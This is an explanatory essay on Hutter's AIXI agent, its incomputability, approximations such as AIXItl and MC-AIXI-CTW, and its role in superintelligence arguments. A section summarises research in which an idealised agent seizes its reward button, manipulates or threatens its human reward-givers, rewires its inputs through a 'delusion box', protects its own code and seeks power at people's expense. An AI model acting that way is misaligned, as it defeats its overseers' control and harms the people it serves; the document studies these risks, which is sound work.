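# Does AIXI's incomputability undermine its use in arguments about superintelligence?

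## What AIXI is and what is argued from it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an artificial agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's starting probabilities.

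Nobody can run AIXI because it is incomputable, which means that no program, however much time and memory it has, always halts with the action AIXI would take. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced the model in 2000, lists this as the model's major drawback. Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) still draw conclusions from AIXI. Critics object that AIXI is poor evidence about agents that people might build, because nobody can build AIXI itself.

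### The agent and the formula

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) models an agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's policy specifies its next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. A good policy yields a lot of reward over the agent's lifetime.

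If the agent already knew which program produced its observations and rewards, it could find the best policy by brute calculation, and Hutter calls that part unremarkable. The hard case is an unknown environment. Hutter has the agent consider every program that might be its environment and give shorter programs more weight. Program length is measured in the language of a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights form the universal prior. Ray Solomonoff devised the scheme in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to agents whose actions change what they see next.

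Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the agent in one line. In cycle $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left( r_k + \cdots + r_m \right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal Turing machine and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$. The last sum adds up the weights of every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict what has already happened. The bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return and each $\max$ picks the best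 action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it acts again. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action to take now. Noisy environments need no extra term because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

As a toy example, suppose only two programs could be the environment, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are $1/8$ and $1/32$, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, while action B gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The expected reward is 0.5 for A and $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ for B, so the agent takes A. If the agent first sees something the 3-bit program would never have output, that program is ruled out and the 5-bit program gets all the weight. The expected reward of B is then 1, while that of A is still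 0.5, so the agent takes B.

With more decisions ahead, the same calculation also leads the agent to explore, because trying B once reveals which program is running. An agent with $m$ actions left expects a total reward of $0.5m$ if it always takes A. If it tries B first and then sticks with whichever action gives more reward, it expects $0.2m + 0.8 \times 0.5(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4$, which is larger when $m$ exceeds 4. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, notes that AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity, because it explores only as long as the expected information is worth the reward it gives up.

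Unlike the toy case, the real definition uses an infinite list of programs. That alone would be manageable, because the definition leaves out programs that merely extend another one, which keeps the total weight finite, and longer programs matter less and less. The小 problem is programs that run forever without producing their next output. Suppose the toy case also had a 2-bit program that has run for a year and output nothing. Its weight is $1/4$, more than the other two together. If it eventually gives rewards of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, then B is worth $9/13$, about 0.69, and becomes the right choice, but if it never outputs anything, A remains right. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can filter such programs out in advance, and AIXI's definition depends on how every one of them behaves.

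### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The same ingredients give a way to score any agent. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the policy can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Legg-Hutter intelligence is therefore average performance over every computable task, with simple tasks counting for more. In the one-decision toy case, "take A" scores 0.5 and "take B" scores 0.2.

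AIXI gets the highest possible score more or less by construction, because it maximises the very quantity that the measure averages. Hutter calls it the most intelligent agent in this sense. No agent can beat AIXI on the weighted average, given the same universal machine for measuring length, but some can beat it in individual environments. In the second toy environment, for example, an agent that always takes B earns 1 while AIXI earns 0.5.

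### AIXI as a ceiling

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues reason about what lies beyond AI of ordinary human ability. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use this average, the Legg-Hutter score, as a loose guide to it. They place human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) at about the level of a median person. To count as superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the upper end of the continuum, which increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach.

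Forecasts of superintelligence usually extrapolate from present systems, which may mislead if future systems are very different. AIXI is useful because it instead gives an upper bound on what those systems could do. Even AIXI has to learn from data, and the theory sets a minimum on how much data any learner needs, averaged over all computable environments. The DeepMind group therefore lists limits on data efficiency, along with limits from physics and complexity theory, among its reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

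The bound has two conditions. First, it covers our world only if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, a widely accepted conjecture that Roger Penrose, among others, disputes. Second, the learners being compared must have the same experience. A new AIXI knows nothing about the world, and Hutter remarks that a robot with an AIXI brain would at first need a teacher to keep it from running out of battery. A trained language model would initially beat it at most things. The DeepMind group acknowledges that even with the same training data, a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is sure to do better only as the set of tasks grows broader. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for a modern combustion engine.

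### AIXI as a predictor of behaviour

A more worrying set of arguments takes AIXI as a model of what a very capable reward-maximiser would do. In the usual example, which appears in *Embedded Agency* (2019), programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. But controlling the button yields more reward than pleasing the people who press it, so AIXI would use its intelligence to take control of the button. Hutter had seen the problem by 2005. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites two pages of his book from that year on the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten them.

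Hutter was less sure that the agent would tamper with its own reward system, which he likened to taking drugs. He thought this unlikely because it would lead to an early death and so to little reward in the long run. But he referred readers to a paper that had reached a different answer, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which gave the argument its most explicit form.

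Ring and Orseau start from modest premises. The agent maximises the reward it receives, which need not match what its designers intended. That reward reaches the agent through a part of the world that the agent can act on. They model this with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's inputs that the agent can program freely. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent has explored enough to assign a substantial probability $P$ to the existence of such a box.

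Suppose the agent programs the box to output a constant reward of 1. Its expected reward is at least $P$, even if the attempt earns nothing in the case where no box exists. Suppose instead that it leaves the box alone and earns an average of $\bar r$ by honest work. Grant honest work the best possible luck, a full reward of 1, in the case where there is no box. The expected reward is then at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$. Using the box wins once $P > P\bar r + (1 - P)$, which rearranges to

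$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent takes control of its reward by the time it is two-thirds confident that it can. If honest work yields 0.9, this threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and it reaches 100 per cent only when honest work already yields the maximum reward. Every estimate used to derive these thresholds favoured honest work, so the agent could switch at a lower level of confidence.

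Ring and Orseau present this as a "statement" with "arguments", not as a theorem. Their case depends mostly on the agent having come to assign a high $P$, which they assume rather than derive. They also have an answer to Hutter's point about death. When they place the agent's own code inside the environment, where it can be damaged, the ideal reward-maximiser in their simplified case behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The risk of death therefore gives it a reason to protect itself while it keeps receiving reward. The comparison with drugs also fails, because this agent overwrites only the reward and still sees the rest of the world accurately.

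Whether an agent would use the box depends on what it maximises. Ring and Orseau found that agents built to reach a goal defined on their observations, or to predict their inputs, would also use it. An agent built to gain knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard's (2014) summary in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Daniel Dewey argued, also in 2011, that an AIXI-like agent that depends on human users for its reward will seek to replace them with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably. To avoid this, he proposed an agent that treats what it observes as evidence about what people value and does not maximise the reward signal itself. Everitt and Hutter (2016) later developed a similar design in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. "Wireheading" means seizing one's own reward,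 and the term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even careful training could not teach a reward-maximiser the difference between the reward and the thing it stands for. Their idealised agent gets a large reward when something about the world satisfies its designers, and has to infer what that something was. One hypothesis is that the state of the world satisfied them, and another is that the sending of the reward did. No observation can refute the second, so the agent has a reason to act on it and intervene in how the reward is sent. In the toy case, both programs fit everything the agent is taught, but one of them assigns more reward to tampering.

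According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

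### AIXI as an exact specification

One can also use AIXI without claiming that any future machine will resemble it. An argument about "a sufficiently intelligent agent" is hard to check unless someone defines that agent. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody had defined the driving problem precisely enough to compute its solution. He offers AIXI as that kind of precise definition for intelligence in general. Muehlhauser and Hibbard value AIXI for the same reason, even if approximating it turns out to be a poor way to build an intelligent agent. They call it the first model of intelligent behaviour across domains that is complete enough to support formal arguments about whole classes of agents.

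Defining an agent exactly raises questions that looser discussion overlooks. When Wyeth and Hutter replaced AIXI's reward with a general utility function, they had to decide how to interpret programs that stop producing output. Some earlier work had interpreted this as the agent's death, which requires assigning a value to a life that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next, which leads to a different mathematics of expected utility.

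A specification can also serve as a counterexample to the view, held by some philosophers, that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis opposes that view, holding that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a restricted version of the thesis, with AIXI as its first example. AIXI's formula does not favour kind goals over cruel ones. If AIXI receives a reward signal paired with any measurable goal, the resulting agent pursues that goal better than any other agent could (up to a constant).

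Armstrong concedes that such agents are either impossible in practice or need incredible amounts of computing power. He asks the reader to imagine an AIXI-like super-agent tasked with designing an ordinary, physically possible AI that would serve the super-agent's goal in our world. He argues that if the design would succeed, an efficient real-world agent with that goal can exist, even if the super-agent cannot.

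## The case that incomputability disqualifies AIXI

Critics who object that AIXI is incomputable may be making any of three objections. The first is that no physical machine can be AIXI. The second is that coping with limited computation is the core of intelligence, and AIXI leaves it out. The third is that theorems about AIXI need not hold for any machine people could build.

### Three complaints

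Nobody disputes that AIXI is impossible to build. Genewein and colleagues, who use it as an upper limit on machine intelligence, list its incomputability as a fundamental problem with the theory. On its own, though, incomputability only rules out building AIXI, which no one plans to do.

In 2019 the computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition quoted by Thórisson (2020) in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*. AIXI meets the knowledge condition, since it starts with almost no knowledge of its environment, but it has unlimited computing resources. Its formula has no term for the time or memory that a decision takes, so AIXI can weigh every possible program before each action. A real agent has to decide which hypotheses to consider, what to remember and when to stop thinking.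 If intelligence consists in making those choices well, AIXI cannot be the most intelligent agent, because it never has to make them.

Stuart Russell's notion of bounded optimality supports the same conclusion. It defines the best agent as the one that runs the best program for a given machine, so what counts as optimal depends on the hardware.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make a recent version of this complaint in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They describe AIXI as "unconstrained but not computable" and object that earlier work on universal AI ignored learning under limited capacity. An agent much smaller than its world may be unable to learn the best fixed policy, so it should keep revising an approximate one. They model such an agent as a small automaton running inside a larger computation and prove that its capacity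 always constrains it. In their setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. AIXI, by contrast, has room for every hypothesis from the start.

But Lewandowski and colleagues score their agents on "interactivity", roughly the ability to keep producing new behaviour that past experience makes predictable. This score favours continual learning by design, so their result doesn't show how far a limited agent that maximises ordinary reward would differ from AIXI.

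The complaint about theorems applies most directly to predictions of behaviour. A proof that AIXI would do something starts from AIXI's definition, which no machine satisfies. For example, Ring and Orseau's agent takes control of its reward once it thinks it likely enough that a delusion box exists. A machine with limited computation might never consider that hypothesis, or might misjudge what the box would yield. Applying the conclusion to real machines therefore requires a further argument that they would resemble AIXI in the relevant way. The claim that AIXI is a ceiling on performance doesn't need this argument, because "No policy has a higher average score than AIXI" already covers every policy, including those that computers can run.

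### Why no program can compute AIXI

The impossibility of filtering out unresponsive programs does not by itself rule out some cleverer method of computing AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that there is no such method, whichever universal Turing machine supplies the prior. In their proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Expected reward is a weighted average over the agent's future, so it lies between 0 and 1 too. The argument runs as follows:

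1. Suppose that some program computes AIXI's next action for every history.
2. Write an environment that runs this program and compares its output with what the agent does. The environment pays 0 for as long as the two agree. The first time the agent does anything else, the environment pays 1, and it keeps paying 1 forever.
3. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some starting weight $w$ greater than zero.
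4. Place AIXI in this environment. AIXI always does what the program computes, so it earns 0 forever.
5. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. The reward it expects therefore sinks towards 0 and at some point drops below $w$.
6. Now consider deviating at that point. The environment has fitted everything that has happened, so its weight is still at least $w$. Deviating there would earn 1 forever, so the expected reward of deviating is at least $w \times 1 = w$.
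7. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Yet it expects less than $w$ while an option worth at least $w$ is open to it. This is a contradiction, so the program in step 1 cannot exist.

If the environment's program were only 10 bits long, for instance, $w$ would be $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. After enough cycles without reward, AIXI would expect less than $w$ from carrying on and at least $w$ from trying something else. It would therefore switch to an action that the program had failed to predict.

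For any deterministic program that controls an agent, someone could write a computable environment that simulates the program and never rewards the agent, although a single different action would have earned full reward from then on. The environment needs enough computing power to run this simulation. No machine running such a program, however advanced, can therefore do well in every computable environment. AIXI itself avoids this problem because no computable environment can simulate it.

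### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. But a computer can start with the guess "no", run the program in question, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and always ends up right, though the computer can't always tell whether a "no" is final. A problem is limit computable if a computer can make successive guesses that converge to the right answer. Whether a program halts on every possible input is a harder question, and no method of successive guesses converges to the right answer for every program.

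Leike and Hutter propose, without proof, that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". AIXI as Hutter first defined it fails this standard for two reasons.

Ties between actions are one obstacle to computing AIXI's choice. If action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0.4, better and better estimates will eventually separate them. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the estimates may put A ahead at one moment and B at the next. Either action would then earn the same reward, but no finite amount of computing reveals whether the two are equal or differ in the thousandth decimal place.

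The other reason is that Hutter's original definition for an agent with an infinite life counts only the rewards in futures where the environment never stops producing output. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no further reward. An agent that follows the original definition takes the second action, because it doesn't count the reward from the first. The definition is also harder to compute, because the agent has to know whether a program will go on responding forever.

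Leike and Hutter fix both faults. They define value recursively, as the next reward plus the value of whatever follows, so every reward counts even if the environment later ends. They also require only an ε-optimal policy, whose expected reward always stays within a small chosen margin ε of the best achievable. Such an agent can estimate the value of each action to within ε/2 and take the one that looks best, without detecting exact ties. The margin can shrink over time, so the agent loses very little expected reward. This version is limit computable for every universal Turing machine.

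The table shows the upper bounds Leike and Hutter prove on the difficulty of each version. Level 1 is computable and level 2 is limit computable. An ordinary computer cannot approach levels 3 and 4, even through successive guesses.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite life, original definition | level 4 | level 3 |
| Fixed lifetime, original definition | level 3 | level 2 |
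| Infinite life, recursive definition | level 3 | level 2 |

These limits do not prove that each version is that difficult. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable only for the original definition with an infinite lifetime, and only for universal Turing machines chosen for the purpose, though they state the result without qualification in their abstract. For an arbitrary universal Turing machine, they prove only that AIXI is not computable.

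Even the repaired agent is incomputable for some universal machines. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives a large weight to an environment with two options. One gives a reward of 0.5 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts, and ends the environment otherwise. An agent that always came within one ninth of the best achievable reward would have to take the second option exactly when the program halts. It would then solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So allowing a small error is not enough to make AIXI computable.

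The difficulty comes from having to learn about an unknown environment, since a computer can find an ε-optimal policy for any known computable environment that never stops responding.

### What approximation from below guarantees

Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms "approximate AIXI from below" and are guaranteed to improve with more computing. In Leike and Hutter's analysis, "from below" describes the totals used to calculate an action's expected reward better than it describes the expected reward itself. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a running total when it finds that the program fits the agent's history. This total never falls and never exceeds the true value. But an action's expected reward is one such total divided by another, the weighted rewards divided by the weight of all the programs that fit. As both totals rise, the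 ratio can go up or down.

In the earlier toy case, for example, action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and a computer is searching for programs that fit the agent's history so far.

- At first it has found only the 3-bit program, which pays 0 for action B, and the 5-bit program, which pays 1. The two totals for B are $1/32$ and $5/32$, so B looks worth 0.2 and the computer recommends A.
- Later the slow 2-bit program turns out to fit as well, and it pays 1 for B. The totals are now $9/32$ and $13/32$. B looks worth about 0.69, so the computer recommends B.
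- Later still, an even slower 1-bit program turns out to fit, and it pays nothing for B. The totals are $9/32$ and $29/32$. B looks worth about 0.31, and the computer goes back to recommending A.

Neither total ever fell, but the extra computing in the second step made the recommendation worse. Limit computability guarantees that the computer's choices eventually settle on an ε-optimal policy, but it comes with no known rate of convergence and no stopping time. In general, no program could supply a stopping time, because running the computation until then would compute the answer.

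Any superintelligence would have finite computing power, and convergence in the limit does not show whether that power would be enough to bring it close to AIXI's behaviour. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force algorithms of this kind would need very rapidly growing computing power to achieve even linear gains in intelligence. So someone who predicts a machine's behaviour from AIXI's needs evidence about that machine, beyond the fact that its method would eventually converge on AIXI.

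### AIXI cannot model itself or an equal

AIXI considers only computable environments, and it is not computable itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot consider itself part of its environment, or consider an environment that contains another AIXI. Yet many arguments about superintelligence concern machines that people might switch off, damage or copy, or machines that face rivals of equal ability. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents, which update probabilities over a set of hypotheses as AIXI does, typically work well only if the true environment is in that set. If two AIXIs interacted, neither one's set would include its true environment, which contains the other AIXI.

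Making the set of hypotheses smaller does not generally help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If each player considers only opponents who cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and who defect from then on, the best response to any such opponent is a strategy of the same kind. Each player's hypotheses therefore include what the other is really doing. But if the set also includes "tit for tat", a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

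Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if the player assigns some probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Large sets of strategies with this property are hard to find, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers. Before Leike's thesis, researchers had found such sets only for small toy examples.

Leike's solution uses reflective oracles, which Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed from ideas by Paul Christiano. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. This one answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Such a program could use the oracle to predict its own output and then output the opposite. This would contradict an oracle that always gave the same answer, so a reflective oracle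 answers at random in such cases. If it gives each answer half the time, the program is equally likely to output 1 or 0.

Leike uses the set of all environments that a computer with a reflective oracle could simulate, which includes every computable environment. An AIXI-like agent that considers the whole set can run on a computer with the same oracle, so the set also includes environments that contain such agents. Each agent can therefore represent other agents as powerful as itself.

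The agent needs a reflective oracle, which no computer can provide. Leike proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, using a search that builds the oracle piece by piece and backtracks when the pieces prove inconsistent. Each piece eventually becomes final, but the search provides no way to tell when. The construction therefore lets AIXI model its equals but does not make AIXI computable. Leike calls the solution "purely theoretical", but suggests that practical methods could be derived from it.

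An agent that can represent its equals may still fail to learn how to respond well to them. Leike's example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. With unfortunate priors, one Bayesian agent can keep playing heads, heads, tails while its opponent always plays heads. The opponent loses two rounds out of three and never tries anything else. Leike shows that agents using Thompson sampling converge on good responses to one another. Such an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while.

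Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and include the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe" containing both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. It gives more weight to simpler universes, as AIXI does with environments. The construction also relies on reflective oracles, so it does not restore computability either. It also leaves Wang's complaint unanswered, because these agents still compute without using any time or other resources.

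An ideal agent would act differently if it modeled itself as part of the world. Suppose two identical copies of an AI play the prisoner's dilemma against each other once. Classical game theory recommends defection, because neither copy's choice can affect the other's. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. This reasoning depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed view of rational choice, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. So even with unlimited computing power, a prediction of how superintelligent systems would treat one another depends on whether the ideal agent models itself this way.

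## The reply from computable approximations

Defenders of AIXI can answer that nobody needs to run it exactly. If programs with limited time and memory can keep AIXI's structure and still act well, its incomputability matters much less. Hutter designed one such program, and other researchers have since run simpler ones on real problems.

### AIXItl

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that limits computing time to $t$ steps per cycle and program length to $l$ bits. Hutter found that building it by simply dropping every environment program that is too long or too slow from AIXI's formula would be useless in practice, because such an agent is sure to beat only agents that plan by brute force within the same limits. A brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit, for example, plays very badly.

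AIXItl therefore searches through policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that could control the agent by itself. In every cycle it outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. Picking the highest rating would favour programs that exaggerate, so Hutter admits only candidates with a mathematical proof that they never overrate themselves. Whatever has happened so far, the rating must not exceed the program's true expected reward under the universal prior. The algorithm runs as follows:

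1. Before the first action, go through every string of bits of a chosen length and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for at most $t$ steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
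4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
5. Observe the response and go back to step 3.

It is possible to prove a lower bound on expected reward even though no program can compute its exact value. Hutter measures expected reward by the weighted rewards alone, without dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the history. The divisor is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change which action is best. The result is a running total that never falls, so a candidate can stop searching at any point and report the sum so far as a lower bound.

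In the earlier toy case, where action A always pays 0.5, AIXItl can choose the worse action even though no candidate overrates itself. A candidate that has found only the 3-bit and 5-bit programs can rate A at 5/64. Another candidate has also found the 2-bit program and can rate B at 18/64, so AIXItl takes B. Suppose the 1-bit program also fits the history but runs too slowly for any candidate to discover this. The true values are then 29/64 for A and 18/64 for B.

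Hutter's theorem covers any program of at most $l$ bits that needs at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a short enough proof. For every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that program's. So AIXItl is optimal in the reward it can justify, which may differ from the reward it earns. A program that acts brilliantly but takes too long to justify its actions will lose to a mediocre one with a higher rating. Hutter doubts that good decisions ever come without some kind of justification, but accepts that this justification may not translate into a provable rating. AIXItl may also switch programs between cycles, and a program may do badly when it has to continue another's plan, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

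Each action takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. With $l = 100$, enough for about twelve characters of text, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs. A machine doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years per action to run each program for even one step. The machine must also search for proofs. It does this only once, but Hutter expects the search to take much longer, since proofs are typically much longer than the programs they describe. Even a 200-bit limit on proof length would leave $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ strings to check.

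Code-breaking shows how much difference computing time makes. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large public number. AIXI needs very little data to learn to read RSA messages, because a short program can find the factors by trying every possibility, and AIXI ignores how long that takes. Hutter notes that AIXItl could do the same in theory, but that no practical amount of preparation time would be enough.

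### An approximation that ran

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced both halves of AIXI, learning and planning, with methods that need less computation. They call the result the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, for Monte Carlo search and context tree weighting.

The agent treats its experience as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the ones just before it. Its hypotheses are trees. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it if the last one was 0. Each branch represents a context, a particular pattern of recent bits, and the tree counts the zeros and ones that have followed it. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the tree predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability $(b + \tfrac{1}{2})/(a + b + 1)$, so one zero and three ones give 0.7.

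As in AIXI, the agent averages the predictions of all its hypotheses and gives more weight to simpler ones. If a tree may look back $D$ bits, listing all the trees would take time of the order of $2^{2^D}$, and $D$ was 96 in most of the experiments. Context tree weighting, a method from 1995, computes the same average in about $D$ operations per bit. For each context $n$, starting with the longest, it calculates

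$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{P}_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here $\hat{P}_n$ is the probability that simple counting gives to the bits seen in that context. The product $P_{n0}P_{n1}$ is the probability of the same bits when the context extends one bit further back, with a separate case for each value of that bit. Repeating this step up to the root covers every tree without listing them.

AIXI's planning considers every possible future. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses its model to simulate a sample of futures a few cycles ahead and averages the reward that followed each action. It spends more simulations on actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. With unlimited simulations, its estimates converge to those it would get by considering every possible future over the same number of cycles.

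Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on nine problems without telling it the rules, and compared it with two other general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. They let each agent explore, then scored it over 5,000 cycles without exploration. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat the other two wherever they were compared. U-Tree became too slow for long runs, and Active-LZ could not handle noughts and crosses in a reasonable time because it had to list every possible observation in each cycle.

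The table shows what MC-AIXI-CTW needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on eight of the problems. The last column gives the score with the same learned model but a simpler planner, which simulates futures without building a search tree.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward per cycle | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
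| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. In that problem, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. Listening helps only while the agent is seated, but it must stand up before it opens a door. On most of the other problems, learning the rules was harder than planning. Kuhn poker has only three cards and two actions, yet the agent needed five million cycles to approach the best possible average reward of 1/18.

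The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent received only 16 bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts. Nobody knows the best possible score, but the agent's score rose with more experience and more search. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

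These were encouraging results for a general agent on a 2010 workstation, but the agent lacked much of what makes AIXI interesting. Its hypotheses cover only patterns that a tree of limited depth can capture, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. AIXI explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, but their agent lacked the computing power to plan far enough ahead to do the same, so they had to make it act at random on at least 90 per cent of cycles at the start of learning.

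### Moving the work into prediction

More recently, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues studied how much of AIXI's planning a good predictor could take over. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), they define an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's. It estimates the reward that would follow each available action if it then behaved as it expects to, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This improves its behaviour by one step, and its predictions about itself adjust to match. They prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and shares its maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence.

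Their proof assumes that the set of policies Self-AIXI considers includes the one it actually follows. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that they never constructed such a set, and supplies one using the reflective oracles described earlier. So Self-AIXI replaces AIXI's exhaustive search with learning, but the ideal agent remains incomputable.

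Kim and Lee (2026) go further in *A Model-Free Universal AI* and drop the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts directly from its history how much reward will follow each action over a fixed number of cycles. It averages over many possible predictors, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Much practical reinforcement learning also works without a model of the environment, but earlier agents with comparable optimality proofs all had one.

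Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best achievable expected reward. This again requires its set of predictors to include the true one, which they arrange with reflective oracles. In one respect the guarantee is stronger than any AIXI can have. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent can offer it for margins below a quarter of the reward scale. AIQI can offer it because it never stops exploring. However, the guarantee compares AIQI with the best anyone could do from its current position, so an agent that ruined its prospects early would still meet the guarantee if it made the best of what was left. Kim and Lee also use their method to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI with fewer assumptions than the 2023 proof.

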